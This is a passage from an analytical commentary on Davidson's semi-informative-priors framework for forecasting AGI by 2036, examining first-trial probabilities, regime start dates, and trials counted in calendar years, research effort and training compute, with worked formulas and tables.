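If AGI depends on one deep insight, such as a new kind of algorithm, it could resemble an unsolved problem in mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a study of such problems by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. In 2014 its researchers collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and noted when mathematicians had proposed each one and when, if ever, they had settled it. They updated the list in 2020. They estimated how long conjectures stay open using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical method that accounts for cases that are still open as well as those that have ended, whereas Davidson's list of inventions has no open cases.

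The share of conjectures still open over time fits an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years, so an open conjecture has a constant chance of about (ln 2)/117, or 1/170, of being settled in the next year. Davidson uses 1/170 as a first-trial probability and gets a 6% chance of AGI by 2036 and 25% by 2100.

Davidson's framework doesn't fit the data perfectly, though. On an exponential curve, a conjecture open for a century is as likely to be resolved next year as one proposed yesterday. With one virtual success, each failure lowers the estimate instead. If AGI behaved like these conjectures, the 64 years of failure wouldn't change the yearly chance, which would still be 1/170, and the probability of AGI by 2036 would be about 9%. You could also keep one virtual success and choose the first-trial probability to match the 117-year half-life. That gives 1/118 and a forecast of 8%. Either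 way, the figure is a little above the one he takes from the conjectures.

Bergal describes biases in the data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which would make conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are. On the other hand, especially hard problems may be more famous, which would make conjectures seem to take longer to solve than they do. The data also include few points from the last hundred years.

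Conjectures also differ from AGI in what counts as success, because a counterexample settles a conjecture just as a proof does. In 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in the plane (The Algorithmic Bridge, *The Month AI Conquered Math*). The nearest equivalent for AGI would be a demonstration that nobody can build it. A rate that includes disproofs is therefore too high for estimating the chance of a positive result. The 1/170 rate also comes from a period when people worked on conjectures without AI. It may still be a fair guide to what someone should have expected in 1956, but it is probably a poor guide to how long today's conjectures will stay open.

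Davidson considers the data on mathematical conjectures better than the data for his other reference classes. But he doubts that building AGI is much like solving a mathematical problem, so he treats the conjectures as the least informative class.

### Settling on 1/300

Davidson favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, preferring the higher end, and says that if he had to pick one number it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He didn't find it useful to combine the constraints with a formula. The bottom of the range roughly matches the tighter lower bound from ambitious research fields. The top matches the looser limit from other current technologies and slightly exceeds the 1/130 limit from historical transformations, which he doesn't treat as strict. The 1/300 figure is the same as his conservative estimate from research fields and is about a factor of three from each end of the range.

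Here is how the choice affects the forecast, with the implied chance of success in the first century as a check on whether each value seems reasonable:

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years, judged at the start | Chance of AGI by 2036, given failure up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/200 | 33% | 5.7% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/500 | 17% | 2.8% |
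| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 1/2000 | 4.8% | 0.77% |
| 1/3000 | 3.2% | 0.52% |

Doubling the first-trial probability nearly doubles the forecast at the bottom of the table but has less effect near the top, where the failures so far lower the forecast more. Another reason Davidson gives for not going far above 1/100 is that very high values would make 64 years of failure strong evidence that AGI is impossible, a possibility he considers separately.

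Davidson calls all four arguments "fairly weak". For each class, he found no good data, or it is unclear how relevant the class is to AGI, or both. He thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three in either direction gives forecasts from 1.6% to 8.9%, which is nearly his whole range of 1.5% to 9%. The range therefore describes how far reasonable judgements might differ and is not a statistical margin of error. He also notes that digits beyond the first don't mean much.

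Davidson hopes that several weak arguments can together narrow the options more than any one of them could alone. This works best when the arguments are independent, but these are not entirely so, because both upper limits rely on a judgement about how rarely technology transforms society. The case against a very small value rests almost entirely on the list of successful research projects, with slight support from the conjectures. A reader who found that list unconvincing would have no strong reason to prefer 1/300 to 1/3000, and choosing 1/3000 would lower the forecast from about 4% to 0.5%. A reader who rejected both upper limits and chose 1/50 would get 12%. The forecast could therefore fall by a factor of about eight but rise by a factor of only about three, so how often ambitious research fails matters more than exactly where the upper limits are set.

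### Lead into gold

In an appendix, Davidson considers the worry that the framework gives too much probability to crazy events. For example, suppose alchemists had searched for 1,500 years without success for the philosopher's stone, which they hoped would turn cheap metals into gold, and you gave the project the same first-trial probability as AGI. With *N* = 300, the chance that someone would find it in the next 16 years would still be 16/1815, or 0.9%, which is far too high.

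We rule out the philosopher's stone mainly because we understand chemistry, not because attempts to make it kept failing. Davidson's method can take this into account in the choice of reference class. No serious field is looking for the stone and no body of experts thinks it feasible, so it doesn't belong with the ambitious research projects and should start with a much lower probability. This classification depends mostly on expert opinion, which can be mistaken. In the early seventeenth century, many learned people thought that turning lead into gold was possible. A forecaster of that time who applied Davidson's test might well have put the stone in the same class as AGI and given it a 25% chance within a century. That may not have been foolish given what people then knew, but it shows that passing the test doesn't guarantee a project is feasible.

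The worry is more serious for many unlikely goals taken together. At a first-trial probability of 1/300 and after 64 years of failure, a project has about a 2.7% chance of success in the next decade. Ten such projects would produce an expected 0.27 successes per decade, which seems acceptable, but a hundred would produce nearly three, which seems too many. Davidson's limit from other technologies is meant to prevent this problem. One could either lower the first-trial probability or be strict about which goals it applies to, and the framework gives no rule for deciding between them.

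### Chess and superintelligence

Another appendix is about whether the method would give similar forecasts for a much easier or much harder goal than AGI. In 1956, AI researchers were also trying to build a program that could beat the best human chess players, and some were trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If all three goals were simply put in the class of ambitious research projects, they would get the same first-trial probability. That can't be right, because AGI is plainly harder than chess, and superintelligence is plainly harder than AGI.

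The other classes help a little. A chess program wouldn't transform society, so the limit based on historical transformations doesn't apply to it, and you could give it a higher first-trial probability. You might give superintelligence a lower one, arguing that it has no historical precedent. But you make these adjustments because you already know which goal is harder, and the classes don't determine how large they should be.

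Davidson says one weakness of the framework is that it is insensitive to small changes in the definition of AGI. His classes rely on vague words such as "ambitious" and "serious", and a slightly easier or harder goal would usually fit them just as well. If AGI no longer had to be as cheap as a human worker, for example, it might arrive years earlier, since new technologies are often expensive at first, but none of the four arguments would lead you to change the first-trial probability. It is therefore better to read the forecast as covering a family of roughly similar milestones than one exact definition.

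### How one could test the method

Davidson writes that ideally he would have collected data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed. His project was mainly about developing the framework, and he used his list of successes instead. With better data, a researcher could test the method on the past. They could list goals that research fields had announced by, say, 1920, without considering how they turned out. They would then choose a first-trial probability for each from what people knew at the time, and count how many fields had reached their goals 50 years later.

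Such a test wouldn't need a huge sample. Over 50 years, the chance of success is 34% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 14% with 1/300 and 5% with 1/1000. From 50 goals you would expect about 17, 7 or 2 successes, numbers different enough to show roughly which value fits best. Finding the failures would be harder, because people rarely write histories of goals that a field gave up.

A later dataset on how new fields develop moves in this direction. *Overview*, the guide to the dataset, describes ten technologies, including fusion reactors, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and AI up to its first slump in funding. For each one, the dataset tracks 30 factors year by year over about a century. Its compilers chose technologies for being important and ambitious, so it avoids some of the bias in a list made up only of successes. However, the main milestone they recorded was the year a young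 field became self-sustaining and was no longer likely to disappear. That could help to show when serious effort begins, but it doesn't show how often fields achieve their goals.

### Classes that reviewers proposed

Reviewers suggested several other reference classes, and Davidson says he isn't sure what values they would lead to. Some would define AGI by its effects, such as machines taking over 90% of present-day jobs or the world economy passing a certain size, so that you could extend past trends in automation or growth. Another was hard business problems, and a more pessimistic one was extremely difficult ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, predicting the future, making gold cheaply from lead and flying to the moon. Only the moon flight has clearly succeeded, so this class would presumably suggest a very low first-trial probability, although people made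 no sustained scientific effort towards most of these ambitions for most of their history.

The remaining suggestion was to measure the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. The reviewers' example for computers runs from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, about a century, which would suggest a first-trial probability near 1/100. Their example for flight runs from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, well over 2,000 years, which would suggest less than 1/2000. Davidson's own list starts aviation in 1900 and reaches the moon 69 years later. The two timelines for flight differ by a factor of about 30 because they use different dates for when people really started trying.

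## When failures start to count: the regime start date

AGI, like flight, has several possible starting dates, and every calculation so far has counted failures from 1956. Davidson calls the date at which counting begins the regime start-time. He defines it as a time such that failure to develop AGI before it gives very little evidence about the chance of success afterwards. For example, knowing that nobody flew to the moon in the fourteenth century would not have helped someone in 1961 estimate how long the Apollo programme would take. Similarly, the absence of AGI in 1850 is weak evidence about how hard AGI is, because nobody had a computer or was trying to build AGI.

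The regime start date affects the forecast only through *n*, the number of failed trials by the end of 2020. With yearly trials, *n* is 64 if you start in 1956, 20 if you start in 2000 and about 7,000 if you start in 5000 BC.

### The candidates

The case for 1956 is that a research field with roughly the right goal began that year. The proposal for the Dartmouth workshop rested on the conjecture that a machine could simulate "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence". From then on, each year without AGI was one in which people had tried and failed to build it. The date also fits how Davidson chose the first-trial probability, since he counted a year as a trial only if a serious field was working on the problem. He notes the possible objection that AI in 1956 was a new branch of computer science that might have turned out to be a fad, rather than a serious field on a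 par with physics or chemistry. If so, the count should start somewhat later.

The main late candidate for the start date is 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with as much computing power as a human brain. On this view, earlier researchers lacked the computing power to build AGI, so their failures are weak evidence about how hard it is for researchers who have enough.

Davidson also considers 1945, the date of the first digital computer, and 1650, roughly when philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. His earliest candidate is 5000 BC, based on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work for as long as societies have existed.

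With one virtual success, these dates give the following chances of AGI by 2036 at four first-trial probabilities:

| Start date | Forecast at 1/50 | Forecast at 1/100 | Forecast at 1/300 | Forecast at 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

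Every cell comes from the same formula as before, 16/(*N* − 1 + *n* + 16). With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the forecast is 16/135 if the regime starts in 2000 and 16/179 if it starts in 1956. With 1/1,000, the forecasts are 16/1,035 and 16/1,079. Starting 44 years earlier adds 44 to the denominator in both cases. That is about a third of 135 but only 4% of 1,035, so the start date matters when the first-trial probability is 1/100 but has little effect when it is 1/1,000.

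In the last row, after 7,000 failures, it makes almost no difference whether you began with a first-year probability of 1/50 or 1/1000. Even someone who had been nearly certain of success in the first year would now give AGI only a 0.23% chance of arriving by 2036.

The start date looked much more important in Davidson's first sensitivity test, which kept Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2. The forecast in that test was 7% with a start in 1800 and 43% with a start in 2000. Most of that spread disappears when the first-trial probability is 1/100 or lower.

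### Seven thousand years of saving labour

The argument for starting in 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate parts of their work, and AGI would let them automate all of it, so they have always been trying to do what AI researchers are trying to do. If you accept this, the lack of AGI since 5000 BC is a very long run of failures, and the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 drops to about 0.2%.

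You could reject the argument at the second step. Someone who builds a watermill is trying to grind grain with less effort, so a mill that can't do a clerk's job isn't a failed attempt at AGI. Counting ancient years also breaks the rule that a trial needs a serious field behind it. Davidson instead accepts the early date for the sake of argument and asks how much difference it should make.

Davidson replies that the 0.2% figure treats all years alike. Epoch AI points out that if each year is one trial, AGI was as likely to arrive in any ancient year as in a year today, because the model gives every trial the same chance of success. That can't be right, because technology now advances far faster. He says this holds on every measure he knows of, including productivity, income per head and the yield of farmland, even though we may already have made most of the easy discoveries. An ancient year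 should therefore count as a small fraction of a trial.

He tries three ways of setting the fraction, scaling each so that the average year from 1956 to 2020 counts as one trial:

- The first weights each year by world population, on the idea that twice as many people make twice as much technological progress.
- The second uses the percentage growth of the world economy that year. He considers this a better indicator of technological progress than population, though estimates for ancient times are poor.
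- The third uses the percentage growth of French GDP per head, as a measure of progress in the most advanced countries. He chose France because the data exist and because it was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times.

Here are the results for a start in 5000 BC, with the unweighted 1956 start for comparison:

| | Population | World economic growth | French GDP per head | Start in 1956 |
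|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials before 1956 | 168 | 220 | 139 | 0 |
| Forecast at 1/2 | 6.4% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 20% |
| Forecast at 1/100 | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Forecast at 1/300 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |
| Forecast at 1/1000 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

For example, one cell of the table combines a first-trial probability of 1/300 with weighting by economic growth. There are 220 failed trials before 1956, 64 more up to 2020, and a further 16 trials by 2036. The forecast is therefore 16/(299 + 220 + 64 + 16) = 16/599, or 2.7%. Without the weighting, the forecast is 0.22%, about a twelfth as high.

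On these weightings, one modern trial is equivalent to between 32 and 50 years of earlier history, on average. The close agreement between three rather different measures is reassuring, though each has its problems. Davidson expects the French figures to understate ancient progress, because better technology often increased the population then instead of making people richer. So 139 is probably too low, and the forecasts based on it are probably a little too high.

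The growth weighting is not very sensitive to errors in ancient economic data. Adding up percentage growth comes close to counting how many times the world economy has doubled. If the modern economy grows by 4% a year, each doubling counts as about 18 trials, however long it took. So if the estimate of world output in 5000 BC is wrong by a factor of two, the count changes by only about 18 trials, and the 2.7% forecast changes by about a tenth of a percentage point.

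The figures for 1650 in the first table are too low. A count starting in 1650 can't contain more weighted trials than one starting in 5000 BC, so at 1/300 the forecast should be at least 2.7%, rather than the table's 2.3%.

With weighted years, a very early start puts the forecast between about 1% and 7%, however optimistic you were at the beginning. Davidson gets 1% to 5% with 0.5 virtual successes, where each failure counts for more. He takes this as a reason to avoid the top of his range, but not as support for a tiny probability. Pushing the forecast below 1% from a first-trial probability of 1/300 would require about 1,220 failed trials before 1956, so an average earlier year would have to count for between five and nine times as much as it does on his three weightings.

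### An earlier start is a lower first-trial probability

With one virtual success, a forecaster who starts with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and then observes ten failures has the same beliefs as a forecaster just starting at 1/20, because virtual and real failures count equally. The first forecaster's nine virtual failures and ten real ones add up to nineteen, the number of virtual failures the second starts with.

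Any early start date can therefore be exchanged for a lower first-trial probability in 1956. If you start in 5000 BC at 1/100 and count 139 trials before Dartmouth, you reach 1956 with a probability of 1/(100 + 139) = 1/239, and from then on you agree in every respect with someone who simply began there. More generally, *n* earlier failures turn 1/*N* into 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). (Davidson gives a version in a footnote that multiplies the failures by *v* where it should divide. The two agree when *v* is 1, but at 0.5 virtual successes the right answer in this example is 1/378, and the footnote's formula gives about 1/170.)

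This makes it easier to judge whether an early date is reasonable. Starting in 5000 BC with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and no weighting is equivalent to starting in 1956 with a first-trial probability of about 1/7000. That is less than half of 1/3000, which Davidson thinks is already hard to defend. The weighted versions give between 1/239 and 1/320, inside his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. So he suggests that anyone who finds a very early start plausible could keep 1956 and lower the first-trial probability somewhat.

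It also means the start date is not really an independent input, at least for early dates. Two people can disagree about whether the count begins with the first cities or with the Dartmouth workshop and still make the same forecast for every future year, if they agree on how likely success looked in 1956 given everything that had happened by then.

Treating the start date as separate from the first-trial probability makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. One of Davidson's upper limits on that probability, 1/130, comes from the rarity of world-changing technologies over the past 10,000 years. If you lower your first-trial probability because of that rarity and also move the start date back to 5000 BC, you have used the same millennia twice. The first-trial probability has to describe the first trial you count. A figure based on what modern research fields achieve describes a year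 of work by such a field, so it is wrong for a first trial in the Bronze Age.

### Late starts and high hopes

The same equivalence holds when the start date moves later. A start in 2000 at 1/100 gives the same forecast as a start in 1956 at 1/56, because it leaves out 44 failures. A start in 2000 at 1/50 is equivalent to a start in 1956 at 1/6, which gives even odds of AGI by the end of 1961. Hardly anyone would choose 1/6 for 1956 after looking at comparable inventions, so the 19% forecast in the first table depends on the claim that failures before 2000 don't count.

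Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the ceiling on the forecast from 20% to 44%. This is the one effect of a later start date that a higher first-trial probability can't reproduce. With a 2000 start, first-trial probabilities of 1/45 or more give forecasts that no first-trial probability can match with a 1956 start.

The largest estimates combine a late start with a high first-trial probability, because failures lower the forecast most when that probability is high. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 adds about three percentage points. A later start adds almost nothing at 1/1000, since all 64 failures together lower the forecast by only a tenth of a point.

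Davidson gives the late start some weight, which raises the top of his calendar-year range from 9% to 10%. The combination has a larger effect when trials measure research effort or computing power, because the failures before 2020 then matter more. With a start in 2000, his highest estimates are 12% for calendar years, 25% for research effort and 28% for computing power.

Whether the combination is reasonable depends on why you chose the late date. If researchers before 2000 lacked something essential, leaving out their failures is correct. You might even raise the first-trial probability, because the 1/100 figure comes from comparable inventions whose histories include early years when inventors also lacked essential tools. But an optimist could also choose a late start just to dismiss the earlier failures. A fair test is whether someone in 1956 could have named the missing ingredient and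 said that the count should begin once researchers had it. Choosing 2000 only because the earlier decades produced no AGI would fail this test, but affordable computing power on the scale of the brain may pass, since a forecaster could have proposed that condition before knowing when it would be met.

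## Counting trials in research effort

Davidson discounted ancient years when he considered a start in 5000 BC, which raises the question of whether to discount the early years of AI research too. Perhaps ten people worked on AI in 1956, while one count he cites found 22,400 people publishing AI research in 2019. Calendar-year trials give both years the same chance of producing AGI. The isolated forecaster receives figures for research effort every year, so ignoring them would be odd.

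Davidson's preferred alternative is to define a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, where a researcher-year is one year of work by one person. When the total is 1,000, the next trial takes 10 researcher-years, and when it is 100,000, the next takes 1,000. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success.

If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate in the long run, so each year contains the same number of trials. Each year contains about 4.2 trials at 4.3% growth and about 10.5 at 11%. In this sense, the definition extends the calendar-year one by counting more trials per year when research grows faster.

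Trials cannot be counted from zero research effort, because a total that rises from zero goes through infinitely many 1% increases. Davidson avoids this problem by assuming that AI research was already growing steadily by 1956. With ten researchers and 11% growth, that implies about 100 researcher-years of earlier work, which may be too high. If the true figure were 10, the extra failed trials would lower his central forecast only from 8.0% to 7.2%.

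### From research to technology

The case for this definition uses a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of AI technology, *L* the number of AI researchers, and δ a positive constant. The model states that

rate of increase of *A* = δ × *L* × *A*^φ.

The exponent φ describes how earlier progress affects later work. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and if it is below zero, ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

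Davidson assumes, as Jones did, that φ is less than 1. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of technology on the left. If φ were 1, *A* would disappear from the right side, and twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. But in the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while growth rates stayed roughly constant, so φ = 1 does not fit. With φ below 1, each further 1% of progress takes more research than the last.

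Now let *R* be the total researcher-years so far. Dividing the original equation by *A*^φ and adding up over time gives

*A*^(1−φ) ÷ (1 − φ) = δ*R*, and therefore *A* = *kR*^m, with *m* = 1/(1 − φ)

and *k* a constant. When φ is 0.5, for example, *m* is 2, and a 1% rise in total research raises the level of technology by 2.01%. When φ is −1, the same rise in research raises it by about 0.5%. Whatever the value of φ, equal percentage rises in research produce equal percentage rises in technology. If we also assume that each 1% rise in technology has the same chance of leading to AGI, then so does each 1% rise in total research.

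That last assumption is the weak point, because AI technology has no agreed unit and so nobody can check whether one 1% rise is like another. Davidson grants that it is not trivial. He defends it by arguing that successive 1% rises seem to involve similar amounts of real progress, and that we are unsure of the effort AGI requires by several orders of magnitude. If you don't know whether AGI needs ten times the research done so far or ten thousand times, it is natural to spread your belief over multiples of that total. The second argument seems better, and it would support the definition even without Jones's model.

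### Why not count every researcher-year equally

A simpler definition would count each researcher-year as one trial. This would follow from Jones's model if φ were exactly 1, but Davidson sees no empirical support for that value. It would also follow if φ were 0, a condition Davidson leaves out, and equal absolute rises in technology, rather than equal percentage rises, had equal chances of producing AGI. But that assumption about absolute rises would imply that impressive breakthroughs become more frequent with each successive 1% of progress, which he doubts.

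The forecasts are also strange. Suppose the field grows by 11% a year and has failed for so long that the initial virtual failures no longer matter. Next year's work will add 11% to all the work done so far, so with one virtual success its chance of success is 0.11/1.11, or about 10%. That chance is the same after a thousand years of failure as after a million. In the early years, there are so few trials that success is very unlikely. Much of the probability therefore falls in one period, and AGI might look much more likely to arrive around 50 years into the research than around 30 or 70. Davidson finds this unreasonable for someone very unsure how hard AGI is to develop.

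He also tried making the number of trials in a year proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers working that year. This allows for diminishing returns within a year but not from one year to the next. He found the results plausible, though the definition has no simple connection to Jones's model.

The 1% definition also doesn't account for any benefit from spreading research over time. A thousand people working for one year count the same as ten people working for a century, although some ideas depend on earlier results. Under all three definitions, growth in the field doesn't count as evidence that the research is going well, which Davidson lists as a drawback.

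### Carrying over the first-trial probability

Comparable inventions gave a first-trial probability for a year, which Davidson converts into one for a 1% rise in research. He could instead have looked up how many researcher-years past inventions took, but he leaves that to future work. If AI research had grown at a rate typical of research fields, changing the unit should not change the forecast. He takes 4.3% a year as typical, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in US research and development from 1930 to 2014, according to a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

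With a yearly first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, you start with 299 virtual failures, each a year long. At 4.3% growth those years contain about 1,265 rises of 1%, so the first-trial probability for a 1% rise is about 1/1266. A doubling of total research starts with about a 5% chance of success. (Davidson gives roughly 6%.)

If AI research actually grows at some other rate, every year holds *r* times as many trials as a typical field's would, where

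*r* = ln(1 + actual growth) ÷ ln(1 + typical growth).

The forecast then has the same form as before, with *N* still the yearly value and both past and future years multiplied by *r*:

pr(AGI by 2036) = 16*r* / (*N* − 1 + 64*r* + 16*r*).

For 11% growth, *r* = 0.1044/0.0421, or about 2.5. The 64 failed years count as 159 trials and the next 16 years as 40, so the forecast is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or about 8%. This is Davidson's central estimate for research effort, nearly double the 4.2% from counting calendar years.

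The forecast doesn't rise by the full factor of 2.5 because faster growth also means more past failures. For the same reason, no growth rate can raise it above 16/80, or 20%, which is also the ceiling for calendar years with a 1956 start. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by *r* shows that constant growth of 11% is equivalent to using calendar years with a first-trial probability of 1/122. This raises the chance of success in the first century of effort from 25% to 45%.

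So the whole increase depends on AI research having grown unusually fast compared with the projects behind the 1/300. Here are the forecasts for a range of growth rates:

| Actual growth of AI research | 1/1000, typical growth 4.3% | 1/300, typical growth 4.3% | 1/100, typical growth 4.3% | 1/300, typical growth 8.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| 7% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 3.6% |
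| 11% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 5.1% |
| 16% | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 6.5% |
| 21% | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 7.6% |

The low end of Davidson's range, 2%, combines 1/1000 with 7% growth, and the high end, 15%, combines 1/100 with 16% growth. The last column comes from an appendix table headed 4.3%, but its numbers are for typical growth of 8.6%, the high end of the individual fields in the Bloom study.

He calls 8.6% conservative, but there is a good case for something above 4.3%. As he notes, an average for all research depends mostly on large fields, and small ones may well grow faster. The right figure would be the growth rate of the fields whose inventions were used to choose 1/300. Several of those fields, such as nuclear physics before the atomic bomb and computing after 1945, were young and probably growing quickly. If so, the yearly first-trial probability already includes the benefit of fast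 growth, and adding it for AI would count it twice. The central forecast would then be nearer 5% than 8%.

### Growth estimates then and now

None of the sources Davidson reviewed directly reported the growth in the number of AI researchers. He had to infer it from papers, conference attendance and a few headcounts:

| Evidence | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed AI papers over 20 years, from 10,319 to 88,429 | 11.4% |
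| AI publications in OECD data, 1980 to 2019 | 9% |
| AI publications in OECD data, last ten years of that period | 3% |
| Attendance at the largest AI conferences, 2011 to 2018 | 21% |
| 22,400 published researchers in 2019, assuming 10 in 1956 | 13% |
| 200,000 researchers in a 2017 count by the company Tencent, assuming 10 in 1956 | 17% |

The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated in an unpublished article that the number of researchers was growing by between 3% and 12%. Davidson preferred the 11.4% figure from the 2019 AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University.

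The two headcounts differ by a factor of nine but give similar forecasts, 8.7% and 10%, because a large error in the final headcount changes the yearly growth rate only modestly when spread over six decades. The choice of what to compare affects the forecast about as much. The AI Index also found that AI's share of all peer-reviewed papers had tripled in those 20 years, so the total number of papers grew by about 5.4% a year. Using 5.4% as the typical rate, so that both rates come from counting papers, gives a forecast of about 7%.

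Growth has since been slower than 11%, at least in papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an average rise of 8.8% a year. The rise in 2024 was 6.3%. The new count draws on a different database, OpenAlex, and includes papers that have not been peer reviewed, so it does not continue the older series, which ended at only 88,429.

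Suppose the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until 2020 and by 6.3% afterwards. The forecast made at the end of 2020 would have been about 6.5%, compared with 5.6% if growth had been 6.3% throughout. The first forecast is higher because total research keeps growing faster than the workforce for some years after hiring slows. The slowdown changes the forecast by one or two percentage points, which is less than the difference between the two values for typical growth.

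Headcounts still depend heavily on who qualifies as a researcher. Stanford HAI reports 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and its figures for 21 countries, which exclude China, add up to about 523,000. That total is 23 times the 2019 count of published researchers, and most of the difference must come from the definition. The OECD, which now takes its publication data from OpenAlex and the Scopus database, warns that methods for measuring AI are still evolving.

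### More researchers than people

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, found it strange to assume that the number of AI researchers grows at a constant exponential rate. If it did, there would eventually be more AI researchers than people.

If the number of researchers grows 11% a year from 22,400 in 2019, it reaches about 130,000 in 2036, which is entirely possible, but exceeds eight billion by the early 2140s. The objection therefore affects forecasts for later dates but not the one for 2036. On the central inputs, with growth continuing at 11%, the chance of AGI reaches one half around 2205, when the field would need trillions of researchers.

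Davidson expects the number of AI researchers to level off by 2100, when the United Nations expects the world's population to stop growing. For his forecasts up to 2100, he assumes that growth falls to 4.3% after 2036. For much longer waits, he assumes that the workforce grows at a constant rate until 2100 and then stays fixed.

Once the workforce stops growing, trials become rarer, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. In the long run, a new trial occurs only when the age of the field has risen by another 1%. This makes very long waits much more likely. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, the probability that AGI takes more than 150 years of effort is 67%, and the probability that it takes more than 1.2 million years is still 41%, compared with about 0.02% under the calendar-year rule. With 12.9% growth until 2100, which would require about 360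 million AI researchers, the probabilities for 150 years and 1.2 million years are 40% and 28%.

Davidson presents this as convenient for readers who want to give more probability to very long waits. It answers Halpern, but only by making it matter much more that the definition ignores time. A fixed workforce would gain almost nothing from another million years of work, which is hard to believe unless AGI is close to impossible. The 1% definition looks reasonable while the field is growing, but much less reasonable once growth stops.

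### When AI systems do part of the research

Davidson's plateau also depends on the assumption, which he mentions in a footnote, that AI systems do not add to the effective number of researchers. That assumption no longer holds in 2026, since AI systems do part of the research. Counting people leaves out this work, and counting papers includes it only where it leads to more papers.

Paper counts are a doubtful guide to the work most likely to produce AGI. Stanford HAI finds that companies made 91.6% of notable AI models in 2025 but wrote only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, while academia wrote 68.1%. Companies also produced only 6 of the hundred most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Publications could therefore grow more slowly while the research most relevant to AGI grows rapidly. Poleg's *Authors per AI Research Paper* also finds that teams are larger than they were three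 decades ago, so the number of contributors may have grown faster than the number of papers.

One could count effective researchers instead, with an AI system that did the work of ten people counting as ten. Suppose the number of human researchers grows by 11% a year throughout, and AI doubles their output from the end of 2026. The forecast made at the end of 2020 would rise from 8% to about 10%. If AI multiplied their output by ten, the forecast would be about 16%. These gains are modest compared with the increase in output because only percentage increases in total research effort matter. A hundredfold increase in output would still raise the forecast to 23%, because the extra trials all lie in the future and add no past failures.

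The multiplier is hard to choose because saying how many researchers an AI system replaces requires judging what the system can do, which the isolated forecaster is not supposed to know. In 1956 a tally of researchers gave little information about how close the field was to AGI, but a tally that counts AI systems as researchers gives a great deal, because a system able to replace people across all of AI research would already meet a large part of the definition of AGI.

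## Counting trials in training compute

Computing power is easier to count than research effort, because an arithmetic operation is the same whether a person or an AI system started it. A system's training compute is the amount of calculation used to build it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop one AI system, so a system that doesn't break the record adds no trials.

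Many researchers think that growing compute is a main driver of progress in AI. Davidson cites Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that can use more computation keep beating methods built on human expertise. The forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 would not have known this, so Davidson adds it to the yearly messages as an extra fact.

The argument for defining trials as percentage rises is the same as for research effort, except that the record amount of compute replaces total researcher-years in Jones's model. It is simplest to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, each of which contains about 231 trials.

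Davidson would have preferred to count the total compute used in AI research, but he found that harder to measure and forecast. He also tried defining a trial by the falling price of compute, but dropped the idea because it leaves out growth in spending.

The count begins with the compute that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020, the price of compute had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude. The largest system by then was OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost around $4.6 million to train. The increase in spending from $1 to $4.6 million adds 6.7 orders of magnitude, for a total of 17.7. Starting at $10 or $100 instead would raise the forecasts by at most one or two percentage points.

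He expected the price of compute to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036. In his conservative case, the largest training run by then costs $100 million, and the record for training compute rises by 3.3 orders of magnitude. In his aggressive case, it costs $100 billion and the record rises by 6.3 orders of magnitude. He called $100 million conservative because spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years from 2012 to 2018, and at that pace it would have passed $100 million within about three years. The $100 billion figure comes from the high end of a tentative forecast by Cotra, and he thought it plausible only if earlier investments had shown large returns.

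### An exchange rate between research and compute

With one virtual success, the formula from the earlier sections carries over. Let *M* be the number of orders of magnitude that would give even odds of AGI, judged at the start. Let *P* be the number that have passed without AGI and *F* the number still to come by 2036. Then

pr(AGI by 2036) = *F* / (*M* + *P* + *F*).

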